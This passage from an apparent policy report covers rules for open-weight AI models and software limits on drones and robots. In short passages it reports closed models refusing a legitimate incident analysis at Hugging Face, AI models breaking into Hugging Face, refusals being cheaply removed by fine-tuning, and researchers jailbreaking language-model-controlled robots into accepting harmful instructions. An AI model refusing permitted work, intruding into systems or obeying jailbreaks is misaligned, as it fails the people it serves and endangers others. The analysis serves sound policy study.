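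Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the danger. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

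The legal basis for the order was weak. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Users of a hosted model see its answers but not its weights. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS has classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The rules on releases to foreigners also omit object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could argue that distillation lets users copy a model's abilities from its answers, but that resembles the laborious reconstruction that the rules already allow. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

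In late June, Commerce let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls nearly three weeks after imposing them, once Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026).

Export controls are a better legal fit for model weights than for hosted access, because giving someone the weights probably counts as a release. The order still worked against hosted access because a single company ran the models and complied within hours. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the exclusion for published software would probably have applied, and no company could have switched off the copies.

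Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 the next day, under a licence that lets anyone use it for anything. The government's reversal does not prove, as Cody claims, that it could not sustain the restriction while similar abilities were available elsewhere. The American government's own testers rated GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from December 2025, so it could not fully replace Fable 5. The order also cut off criminals who used Fable 5 through false accounts, along with a much larger number of lawful customers.

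### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if they act at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint must be a place where officials can identify the parties and stop a transfer. According to Just Security, export rules assume separate transfers between known parties, so they work poorly for anonymous users. Unlike a shipment of chips, a download from Hugging Face may have no buyer, seller or address that anyone can verify.

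Before publication, regulators could control a model's weights, because they sit on a few computers belonging to one company. But an American developer can escape most export rules by publishing, so the Commerce Department would first have to narrow its exclusion for published software. After publication, regulators can mainly control chips and rented computing.

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. In July 2026 a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Chinese companies could also rent such chips abroad, because the ban covered physical exports but not remote use.

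BIS moved to close that gap on 16 November. KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that overseas data centres must now identify their end users if they serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. BIS also requires additional licences, case by case, for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion.

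Ten days later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported the likely effects, citing people familiar with the companies. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters, in November. It now hopes to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

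The rule cannot have caused the whole delay, because GLM-5.5 was already late. One of the sources partly blamed companies' improved defences against distillation. In October, Anthropic said that its measures had cut extractable reasoning by 90 to 99 per cent and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Developers may also work around a chip shortage. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like models three or four times its size.

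If the delays happen, they will affect non-state actors indirectly. Suppose that the best open model always comes from one developer, trails closed models by three months on release day, and stays the best until that developer's next release. With six months between releases, the average lag is six months (3 + 6 ÷ 2). With a year between them, it is nine months (3 + 12 ÷ 2). Defenders would gain three months on average, though another developer could reduce that gain by releasing a model sooner. The delays would not affect anyone who was content with Kimi K3 or with a small model that runs on a laptop.

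### American measures against Chinese open models

The launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 alarmed officials in Washington, mostly for commercial reasons. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, and that the Treasury Secretary said sanctions were possible. Both complaints were about stolen technology rather than what a criminal might do with the weights.

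Officials looked for ways short of a ban to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, such as procurement rules and cybersecurity warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). They also considered the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled items. A government panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan reported in June (*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026).

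Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that the government had still listed nobody over distillation by mid-October. Congress was considering two narrower restrictions. With November's chip rule added, the main measures stand as follows:

| Measure | Whom it binds | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List designations over distillation | Suppliers of the listed developers | None by mid-October 2026 |
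| Treasury sanctions | Americans who deal with the developer | Threatened in July 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and companies that sell them software | Introduced on 1 October 2026, not law |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department and its suppliers | Proposal in mid-October 2026, not law |
| Rule on remote use of chips | Chip sellers and overseas data centres | In force since November 2026 |

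The Entity List is poorly suited to stopping free downloads because it restricts what others send to a listed company, not what the company releases. Listing K3's developer could deprive it of chips and software and would probably deter some American customers, but it would not in itself make K3's weights illegal to possess. Sanctions go further because they can forbid all dealings with a company. However, the main American sanctions law bars controls on "informational materials", and a user could argue that freely published weights qualify.

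The procurement bills would protect the government from foreign software it does not trust. Section 1651 would also cover models fine-tuned, distilled, shrunk or merged from a restricted one, so that a supplier could not evade it by renaming the model. This would be hard to enforce when a maker conceals a model's origin. The bills also would not affect a fraud ring, because it does not sell software to the Pentagon.

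A general ban would also hurt defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. Uren reports that this let it go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. A ban that removed GLM-5.2 from lawful use would have denied Hugging Face this tool without hindering its attackers.

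The voluntary federal review of new models apparently still excludes open ones. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies. He also doubts that the review is voluntary for closed models, since a company that refuses might face another order like the one in June. That threat would matter much less to a foreign developer that gives its model away as a download. Truth on the Market favors abandoning export controls that do not work and relying more on the firms that provide access to models. No federal law currently requires anyone to have an open model reviewed before publishing it.

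### Are model weights speech?

An American law that required a review before model weights are published could conflict with the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping people from publishing something instead of holding them responsible afterwards. If publishing weights counts as speech, requiring developers to get a licence first would look very much like prior restraint.

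American courts faced a similar dispute in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon under export rules. The State Department let an engineer named Philip Karn export a book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code. Supporters of the encryption program PGP later printed its code in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the pages.

Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish it online. In 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. They regarded source code, the form of a program that people write and read, as a way for programmers to exchange ideas. They also objected that the rules set officials no firm deadline and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court. But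 the full court withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before it ruled.

In 2000 another appeals court ruled for Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that the government may have good reasons to regulate what a program does. The encryption cases settled less than people often suppose, because neither produced a lasting ruling that the government cannot require a license to publish dangerous software.

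The government has fared better in disputes over gun-printing files. In 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed posted the design of a 3D-printable plastic pistol. People downloaded the files some 100,000 times in the roughly two days before the State Department ordered the company to take them down. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the order during the company's lawsuit because of the possible harm to national security. It did not decide whether the files were speech. The Trump administration agreed in 2018 to let the company publish, but several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the agreement on procedural grounds. Copies of the files circulated online throughout these disputes.

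Since 2020 the Commerce Department has required a licence to post a file that a printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame. The department's rules usually exempt published software, but it made an exception for these files and could try to write a similar one for the weights of dangerous models. The new rule might survive in court more easily if, like the gun rule, it covered only files that a machine can use directly and not the papers that explain them.

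Lawyers disagree about which precedent fits. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights are mainly instructions for a machine. An opposing essay in Lawfare describes language models as models of expressive activity with a strong claim to be "pure speech", which the government could restrict only for a compelling reason and by the narrowest means. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the middle position that weights may have some First Amendment protection without making every safety law unconstitutional.

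Rozenshtein's distinction is persuasive for the weights file itself. Printed as text at 3,000 characters a page, Kimi K3's weights would fill about a billion pages, and nobody could learn anything by reading them. But developers release weights together with code and research papers, and a rule may affect all three. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but probably not its weights. It still describes a rule against open release as a prior restraint.

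*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court set out the standard protections in 1965, in a case about film censorship. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to justify a refusal, and bear the burden of proof. The court must then rule promptly. For AI models, an agency might have 30 days to produce test results showing that a version without safeguards was dangerous. The weights could stay private while a judge considered the evidence.

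Under such a procedure, the government would give up some speed and secrecy, and it would probably lose some cases in which the danger was real but hard to prove. But its decisions would be more likely to last. The June order shows why such a procedure is needed, since Anthropic received no written explanation and export law exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

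A licensing system would bind American developers and perhaps American repositories. A foreign company publishing from abroad has little claim to First Amendment protection. But Americans have a right to receive foreign publications, so they could still challenge a ban on Chinese model weights in court.

### China's draft controls

If most of the strongest open models are Chinese, the Chinese government has more influence than any other over what people will be able to download next. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, considers both demands sincere and notes that Chinese regulations on generative AI emphasize development and security equally. In August he thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them.

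On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster explained the plan, which Stan (2026) summarised in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*. The ministries would ban exports of large models trained on "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. They would also restrict exports of highly capable AI agents and ban exports of those built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work.

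The draft also sets thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than two trillion parameters, or abilities that rank among the world's top ten. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the parameter threshold. GLM-5.4 is well below it, but the ability ranking could still cover an efficient model below the size limit. Someone would have to decide which tests determine the top ten, and a model's rank could fall within weeks as others appeared.

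The Chinese ministries would require companies to register before exporting a listed technology, but would let them offer even a restricted model to foreigners through an API, an app or a website. In June the US Commerce Department did nearly the opposite, restricting hosted access and leaving published weights alone. The Chinese approach is better aimed because it would supervise the transfer of the model itself, which nobody can undo.

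According to the same account, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. The ministries were still collecting comments, which suggests that leading companies were treating the draft as if it were in force. The comment period closed on 15 November, and the proposal appeared to still be a draft in early December.

The controls bind Chinese developers, and officials could use them to keep a dangerous model from non-state actors everywhere by blocking the release of its weights. But the reported aims are to protect Chinese data, sensitive uses and computing technology. The summary includes no requirement that developers test what criminals could do with an altered model, so a company might register successfully and publish a model that helps criminals a great deal.

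### The European Union's AI Act

European law, unlike the Chinese draft, deals with misuse. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies, including foreign ones, that put general-purpose models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) on the European market. These providers normally have to keep technical documentation and give information to businesses that build on the model.

Open models are exempt from those two duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share them and the provider publishes the weights and basic information about the model. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence requires large users to negotiate separate terms. K3 would probably not qualify, because its licence requires this of large hosting businesses.

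The exemption does not cover the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American rule of 2025 and the Chinese draft. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider that intends to publish the weights cannot count on filters or account checks to reduce risks, so for some models the only way to comply may be to withhold the weights. This is not explicit in the Act, and no court has ruled on it.

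These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Someone who fine-tunes a model may also become a provider, but under the guidelines this generally happens only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it has no duties as a model provider. A gang that runs the altered model privately is also not putting anything on the market. The Act can make the original developer more careful, but it does little to stop people who alter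 the model later.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Developers can also set conditions themselves. In 2022 an international group of researchers released the language model BLOOM under a licence that listed forbidden uses, and Meta's Llama licences prohibit terrorism, weapons development and military use, among other things. Such licences are not open source by the usual definition, which does not allow a licence to exclude any field of activity.

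The owner of a model enforces its licence through private lawsuits, for breach of contract or, if copyright protects the weights, for infringement. In 2008 an American appeals court confirmed that owners can enforce the conditions of an open-source software licence through copyright. It is unsettled whether copyright also covers weights, because an automatic process produces them rather than a human programmer. If it does not, the licence is at most a contract with the people who accepted it, who may not include someone who got the file from a torrent.

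Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers connected to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta replied that its terms forbade this, but it had no practical way to take the model back, and suing a military institute in China would have been pointless.

Licences have more effect on organisations with lawyers than on criminals. A bank will not knowingly break one, nor will a large cloud company, which could owe heavy damages if it lost in court. A ransomware gang already risks prison for extortion, so it has no reason to worry about breaking a contract. A prohibition in a licence still helps repositories, because it gives them a simple ground for removing a version advertised for fraud.

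### Punishing misuse

Criminal law applies directly to attackers, whether they used an open model, a closed one or none. Breaking into computers, committing fraud and making biological weapons are already crimes in most countries. In the United States it is also a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, intending or knowing that they will use it for violence. Knowingly helping a listed terrorist organisation carries up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies.

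These offences depend on what a person knew or intended. That protects a developer who publishes a general-purpose model, since it does not know which users will misuse it. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against someone who fine-tuned a model for a terrorist group or sold one to thieves as a burglary tool.

Some laws forbid possessing the material. In Britain, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be a crime even without proof of a plan, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. A general-purpose model probably would not count. In 2025 the British government proposed a more specific offence of possessing AI tools designed to make sexual images of children. A possession offence suits models with one obvious purpose, but it is less suited to a model that can find software flaws, because the person who has it is as likely to be a security engineer as a criminal.

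Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of arrest deters crime more than the length of the sentence. Open models weaken this deterrent somewhat, because someone who runs one privately leaves no records with a provider. Offenders still leave other traces, such as payments from victims, messages to accomplices and purchases of chemicals or parts.

The hacking group Scattered Spider shows how slowly prosecution can work. Its members broke into two American casino companies in 2023 and Transport for London in 2024. A British court sentenced two of them, aged 18 and 20, to five and a half years each in July 2026. The US Justice Department links the group to more than 100 intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments. Uren reports that many members were teenagers, that the FBI does not arrest teenagers before they turn 18, and that they are hard to deter with distant punishments.

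The arrests may still prevent later attacks. Security companies believe two to four people organised much of what Scattered Spider did, so imprisoning a few people could disrupt the rest of the group. Laws against preparing an attack also let the police intervene before anyone is hurt, if they learn of the plan in time.

Legal penalties are least likely to deter the people who could do the most harm. An attacker who expects to die gives little thought to a prison sentence, and no police force is coming to arrest the members of a group that governs its own territory, like the Houthis. Foreign countries can convict those members in their absence and seize any money they keep abroad. They can also prosecute the dealers who sell the group motors, radios and chips, since dealers usually have businesses and bank accounts in places where the law is enforced.

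## What software restrictions on drones and robots can do

Kreps wanted manufacturers to build limits into their machines, such as software that stops a drone from flying over an airbase. These limits apply to every buyer, including people beyond the reach of any police force, whom the threat of prison does little to deter. How well the limits work depends on which drones attackers fly and who controls the drones' software.

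### Who attacks with drones

*Taking Fourth-Generation Warfare to the Skies?* (Haugstvedt and Jacobsen, 2020) uses public sources and databases to document the 440 drone attacks that Kreps cites. Nearly all took place between August 2016 and March 2020. The attackers preferred military and other protected targets, and none of the attacks caused mass casualties. Haugstvedt (2024) found the same preference, except among the Houthis, who were more willing to attack airports, energy plants and merchant ships.

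Islamic State's cheap quadcopters almost halted the Iraqi campaign one day in early 2017, according to the American general Raymond Thomas, whom Braun quotes in *Miniature Menace*. About 70 drones flew within 24 hours, as many as 12 of them overhead at once, and the troops below could respond only with small arms.

Many other groups have since done the same. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), by the conflict monitor ACLED, counts 469 armed groups that had attacked with drones at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. More than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state actors were still in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), but the number elsewhere is no longer small.

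JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, began its drone attacks in September 2023, when it dropped two bombs from a quadcopter in central Mali. Neither exploded. By mid-November 2026 it had carried out 187 drone attacks, or 235 including those of separatists who are now its allies, according to *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). Experts interviewed for the article said the groups bought commercial drones, smuggled them into the desert and refitted them. The separatists say Ukrainians also gave them a 30-day course in 2023. Ukraine denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region.

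Guerrilla groups in Colombia made 121 drone attacks from January to May 2026, killing 21 people and wounding 145, according to B.T.'s *Guerillaer i Colombia mere end fordobler droneangreb i 2026* (2026). That was 146 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, which implies about 49 attacks in those months. But ACLED reports a defence ministry count of 333 attacks for all of 2025, up from 61 in 2024 and none in 2023. Either attacks became much more frequent after May 2025 or the two offices count differently, so the 146 per cent increase does not show that attacks were still becoming more frequent in 2026.

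Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) records 221 attacks by cartels and other criminals in Mexico between 2021 and 2025. Nobody died in 194 of them, and the other 27 killed 77 people. The attackers usually dropped explosives from small commercial drones. The US National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC, 2025) knew of no cartel drone attack inside the United States.

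### Pilots and autonomy

Few of these attacks seem to have needed AI. Typically a person watches the drone's camera feed and steers by radio, while simple software keeps the craft level. With automatic navigation, the drone follows a programmed route without anyone steering. Farmers and surveyors use it every day, and open-source autopilots have offered it for years. Automatic targeting software picks out an object in the camera feed and steers the drone towards it, and the most advanced form also chooses what to attack.

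The counts above don't separate piloted drones from drones that choose their own targets, although the difference could matter a great deal. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a small group can use only a few piloted weapons at a time because each needs a pilot. If its drones chose their own targets, the group could launch as many as it could buy, and defenders would have no radio link to jam or trace. Russell thought nobody could stop the code from spreading, so he proposed that every maker of civilian drones check its customers and build geofencing and hardware kill switches into the aircraft.

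His worry about numbers is reasonable, but the attacks so far give little support for making AI the focus of drone policy. Limits on where a drone can fly apply whether a person or a program is steering it, provided the manufacturer's software still controls it.

### How geofencing works

Geofencing is software that stops or warns a vehicle when its measured position is in or near a listed area. Fortune (2015) describes an early version by DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones. It works in four steps:

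1. The drone's receiver calculates its position from satellite signals, usually to within a few metres.
2. The software compares the position with a stored map of zones. If a zone is circular, the drone is inside it when its distance from the centre is less than the radius.
3. In a strict system, the motors do not start inside a zone, and a drone arriving from outside stops at the edge. In a weaker system, the pilot sees a warning and decides whether to continue.
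4. A pilot with a verified account can unlock some zones temporarily, for example to inspect a building near an airport.

A strict system has to act before the drone reaches the edge. A drone flying at 15 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop (15² ÷ (2 × 5)). If the measured position could be wrong by 5 metres, braking should start about 28 metres from the edge.

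Geofencing, which stops a drone from flying in areas marked on its software's map, can protect fixed sites such as airports, prisons and military bases. It does little for a convoy in Mali or a temporary police post in Colombia. A manufacturer could block flights across a whole war zone, but that would also ground drones used by journalists and aid workers there.

### Other limits

Remote identification, or Remote ID, works like an electronic number plate. The drone broadcasts by radio an identifying number, its position, and the position of either the pilot or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but usually only the authorities can match the number to a name. Remote ID may deter someone who fears arrest, and it helps police find the pilot while the drone is still in the air, but it does not stop the flight.

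Signed firmware protects the other limits from tampering as long as the signature check works. The manufacturer uses a secret key to attach a digital signature to each official version of the drone's software. The drone checks the signature when it starts and does not run a version that someone has changed. However, the owner can still replace the circuit board with one that has no check.

Account activation limits what a new drone can do until its buyer registers online. In 2017 DJI announced that its drones would stay within 50 metres of the pilot, fly no higher than 30 metres and send no live video until they were activated. Activation creates a record that investigators can use, and it lets the company refuse a customer. False names and second-hand sales weaken both effects.

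Manufacturers can also cap a drone's height, speed or range. A height cap keeps careless hobbyists away from airliners, but it does not stop an attacker from flying low to drop a grenade on a police station.

| Measure | Main effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence that blocks | Prevents flights in listed places | Protects nothing that is missing from the map |
| Geofence that warns | Informs careless pilots and deters a few others | The pilot can ignore it |
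| Remote ID | Helps tracing and deters people who fear arrest | Older and home-built drones may not transmit |
| Signed firmware | Prevents changes to the other limits | Does not cover replacement parts |
| Account activation | Helps tracing and can prevent use by a refused customer | False names and resale |
| Caps on height, speed or range | Prevents some dangerous flights | Many attacks fit within the caps |

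### What happened at DJI

DJI voluntarily introduced geofencing in 2013. Early in 2017, while Islamic State was flying DJI quadcopters around Mosul, the company extended its no-fly zones to large parts of Iraq and Syria. Whether this reduced drone attacks is unknown, since the group was also losing territory. Righetti and Boulanin say in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) that groups like Islamic State have used commercial drones with open-source software partly to counter no-fly zones. In April 2022 DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine, but its drones continued to reach both armies through resellers.

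DJI has since removed most of its flight blocks. In January 2024 it began replacing no-fly zones with warnings in the UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. DJI (2025) announced the same change for the United States from 13 January 2025. The app now displays the official zones of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, and alerts pilots who approach one. The change takes effect only when owners install the update, so some old drones may still have the blocks.

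DJI gave three reasons for replacing geofences with advisories: regulators now publish their own maps, Remote ID makes enforcement easier, and the law holds the pilot responsible. Some suspected retaliation, because ten days earlier the US Commerce Department had taken a step towards banning the company's drones. Moore reports in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that DJI denied any political motive. The denial is plausible, since the European changes had begun a year before.

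The best evidence that blocking take-off worked comes from a former member of a counter-drone team, writing in Commercial UAV News' *Understanding and Contextualizing the DJI Drones GEO System Updates*. Dozens of times, the team detected a DJI drone or its controller being switched on and off inside protected airspace by a pilot who could not work out why the motors would not start. Police used the delay to find the pilot before take-off. The former team member expected more incidents without the blocks and thought DJI was too confident in Remote ID, since some receivers have technical limits and many older drones probably do not comply. According to the same article, however, pilots could always get past the blocks by requesting an unlocking code or altering the drone.

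Other cases are weaker evidence about geofencing than they first seem. Jalopnik's *DJI Will No Longer Stop You From Flying Your Drone Over Airports* credits geofencing with ending a panic over drones in New Jersey in December 2024, when the FAA closed the airspace above 22 communities. But federal agencies had concluded that many of the "drones" were ordinary aircraft or stars, which geofencing does not affect. On 8 January 2025, five days before the change in the United States, a DJI drone damaged a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles. Moore notes that the aircraft seems to have been outside the restricted zones, so a block might not have prevented the collision.

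These accounts don't measure the effect of removing DJI's blocks, but researchers could reasonably estimate it because DJI removed them in different countries at different times. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed the first group in June 2024, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. Researchers could compare reported incursions at airports in early and late countries. If incursions rose by 30 per cent in the first group and 10 per cent in countries that still had blocks, removing the blocks might account for about 20 percentage points of the first group's increase. However, careless pilots would cause most of those incursions, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about terrorists.

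### What the rules require in 2026

The United States does not require manufacturers to block flights into restricted areas, but it does require Remote ID on most drones that owners must register, which includes nearly all those weighing at least 250 grams. The FAA has fully enforced this requirement since March 2024. Manufacturers must design new drones with built-in Remote ID so that they cannot take off if the equipment fails its self-test, and must make tampering difficult. People who build their own drones are exempt from these design rules. They still have to attach a separate transmitter or fly at an approved site, but their drones can take off even if they do neither.

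American no-fly areas therefore rely mostly on penalties. In October 2026 the government prohibited unauthorised drone flights within one nautical mile of the Mexican border (Ryan, 2026, *New Drone Restrictions In Place Along Southern Border*). The FAA has also proposed letting critical sites apply for restrictions that would normally run from the ground up to 400 feet. *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (sUAS News, 2026) compares these to a "virtual no trespassing sign". During the 2026 World Cup the FBI seized 13 drones near the venues in Atlanta, and pilots faced fines of up to $100,000 (Kieldsen, 2026, *FBI is seizing drones at the World Cup*). Seizure can end a flight only after someone has noticed the drone.

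European rules require slightly more of manufacturers. Since January 2024, new drones in the EU's main consumer classes above 250 grams have needed Remote ID and "geo-awareness", software that holds a map of restricted zones and alerts the pilot. The law allows manufacturers to block drones from entering these zones but does not require it. Any block must not make the flight unsafe, and the pilot must get a clear message about it.

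The UK introduced similar requirements for new classes of drone on 1 January 2026. Older and home-built drones that weigh 100 grams or more and have a camera must comply with its Remote ID rule by January 2028. The British rule will then cover more home-built aircraft than the EU's product standards do, but someone planning an attack is unlikely to fit the required transmitter.

American policy is meanwhile pushing buyers away from DJI, the company that went furthest with geofencing. The former counter-drone officer knew of no other manufacturer that had done as much to restrict flights. The Trump administration announced a ban on Chinese-made drones in 2025, citing national security. Bode (2026), in *The Trump FCC's Chinese Drone Ban*, regards the policy as protectionism, and puts the market share of DJI and similar makers at 70 per cent. The communications regulator has since proposed removing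 models it had already approved, according to TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC*. Whatever its effect on data security, the ban makes it harder for the government to get a blocking system into most American drones through one company.

### Open flight software and separate parts

A drone that someone assembles from parts need not have any of these limits. Open flight-control programs such as ArduPilot can keep a drone inside a virtual fence, but the user sets the fence and can delete it. A law requiring fixed no-fly zones would bind at most the project's official version, not altered copies.

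Militaries already use open flight software widely. Righetti and Boulanin cite Betaflight, multi-rotor flight software that Ukrainian manufacturers now use in attack drones. ArduPilot's developers have pledged not to knowingly help anyone turn it into a weapon, yet Ukraine used it to attack Russian air bases in June 2025. Many people think Ukraine was right to do so, but the example shows that the developers have little control over how others use their software. An armed group could use the same software.

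Mexican cartels buy complete drones, parts such as motors and flight controllers, and add-on software and firmware. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026) summarises a seminar at which researcher Austin Doctor said buyers of drone parts face fewer limits than buyers of guns. Police have found workshops where one cartel modifies its drones.

A government could require every flight-control board to run only signed, approved firmware. That would prevent some misuse, but it would also end much of the work that hobbyists and university laboratories do with drones, and a skilled builder could use a general-purpose circuit board instead. Checks on bulk orders of motors, radios and batteries would probably hinder an armed group more because these parts, unlike software, cannot be downloaded.

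Still, many attackers prefer to buy a finished product. The drones in the Mexican and Sahelian attacks were mostly commercial models, which are cheap, reliable and quick to learn. Some of these attackers would presumably give up if the drones that are easiest to use stopped working.

### How many attacks could restrictions prevent?

A rough estimate needs three proportions, and nobody has measured any of them. Suppose 80 per cent of would-be attackers would choose a restricted product, 60 per cent of those cannot defeat the limit, and half of the people it blocks do not switch to another drone or weapon. The share of attempts prevented is:

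0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.24

Out of 100 attempts, 80 would start with a restricted drone and the limit would block 48. Of those 48 attackers, 24 would give up and 24 would find an alternative. The other 76 attempts would go ahead. The result varies enormously with the kind of attacker, as these equally hypothetical figures show:

| Attacker | Chooses a restricted product | Cannot defeat the limit | Does not switch | Attempts prevented |
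|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone individual with little skill | 90% | 80% | 60% | 43% |
| Criminal business | 70% | 40% | 20% | 6% |
| Group that holds territory | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |

Stronger firmware and tighter control of alternatives can prevent the same share of attempts. In the original example, raising the proportion who cannot defeat the limit from 60 to 90 per cent would prevent 36 per cent of attempts, and so would raising the proportion who do not switch to an alternative from 50 to 75 per cent. Replacing a block with a warning, as DJI has done, brings the proportion who cannot defeat the limit close to zero among people who mean to attack.

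The 24 per cent figure is probably too high for geofencing alone, because it assumes that the map of restricted areas covers every target. If it covered only half, the figure would fall to 12 per cent. The reduction in harm would be smaller still if the people who gave up were the least capable. If their attacks would have done half the average damage, preventing 12 per cent of attempts would avert only 6 per cent of the harm. But a blocked attacker who approaches new sellers gives the police another chance to notice.

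### Robots on the ground

Walking robots have been less useful to armed groups than drones because they are slower, cost more and cannot fly, but their manufacturers have still tried to set limits early. In October 2022 six organisations, including Boston Dynamics, the Chinese company Unitree and Open Robotics, published a letter against arming general-purpose robots. They promised not to add weapons to their own robots or help others do so, to review how customers plan to use the robots where possible, and to look into technical features that would reduce the risk, and they asked governments for rules.

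The letter did not object to weapons that governments already used, and it has no means of enforcement. Righetti and Boulanin call it very narrow in scope. They also mention ROS-M, a military version of the Robot Operating System, for which Open Robotics is best known. An open licence allows such uses whatever the original developers have promised. A manufacturer's pledge also does not bind customers, who can mount weapons on robots themselves. In May 2024 Chinese soldiers on exercise in Cambodia displayed a four-legged robot that closely resembled a Unitree model and had a rifle on its back.

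Contracts give manufacturers a little more influence. Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm its robots, which gives it grounds to withdraw access, refuse software updates or sue. These measures matter more for a complicated robot that needs regular support than for a cheap drone that its owner expects to lose.

AI makes robots' built-in restrictions less dependable. Robey and colleagues, cited by Righetti and Boulanin, got robots that take orders through language models, including a Unitree robot dog, to accept harmful instructions. Training the language model to refuse such instructions is therefore weak protection. Engineers can separately limit speed or force in the robot's basic control software. Persuasive prompts can't override that limit, but someone who can replace the software can remove it.

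Righetti and Boulanin expect the problem to grow as open models become able to control many kinds of robot. A group that wants to reuse robotics research now usually has to do a lot of engineering first. A general model that already works on several machines would remove much of that work.

### A roadmap for open robotics

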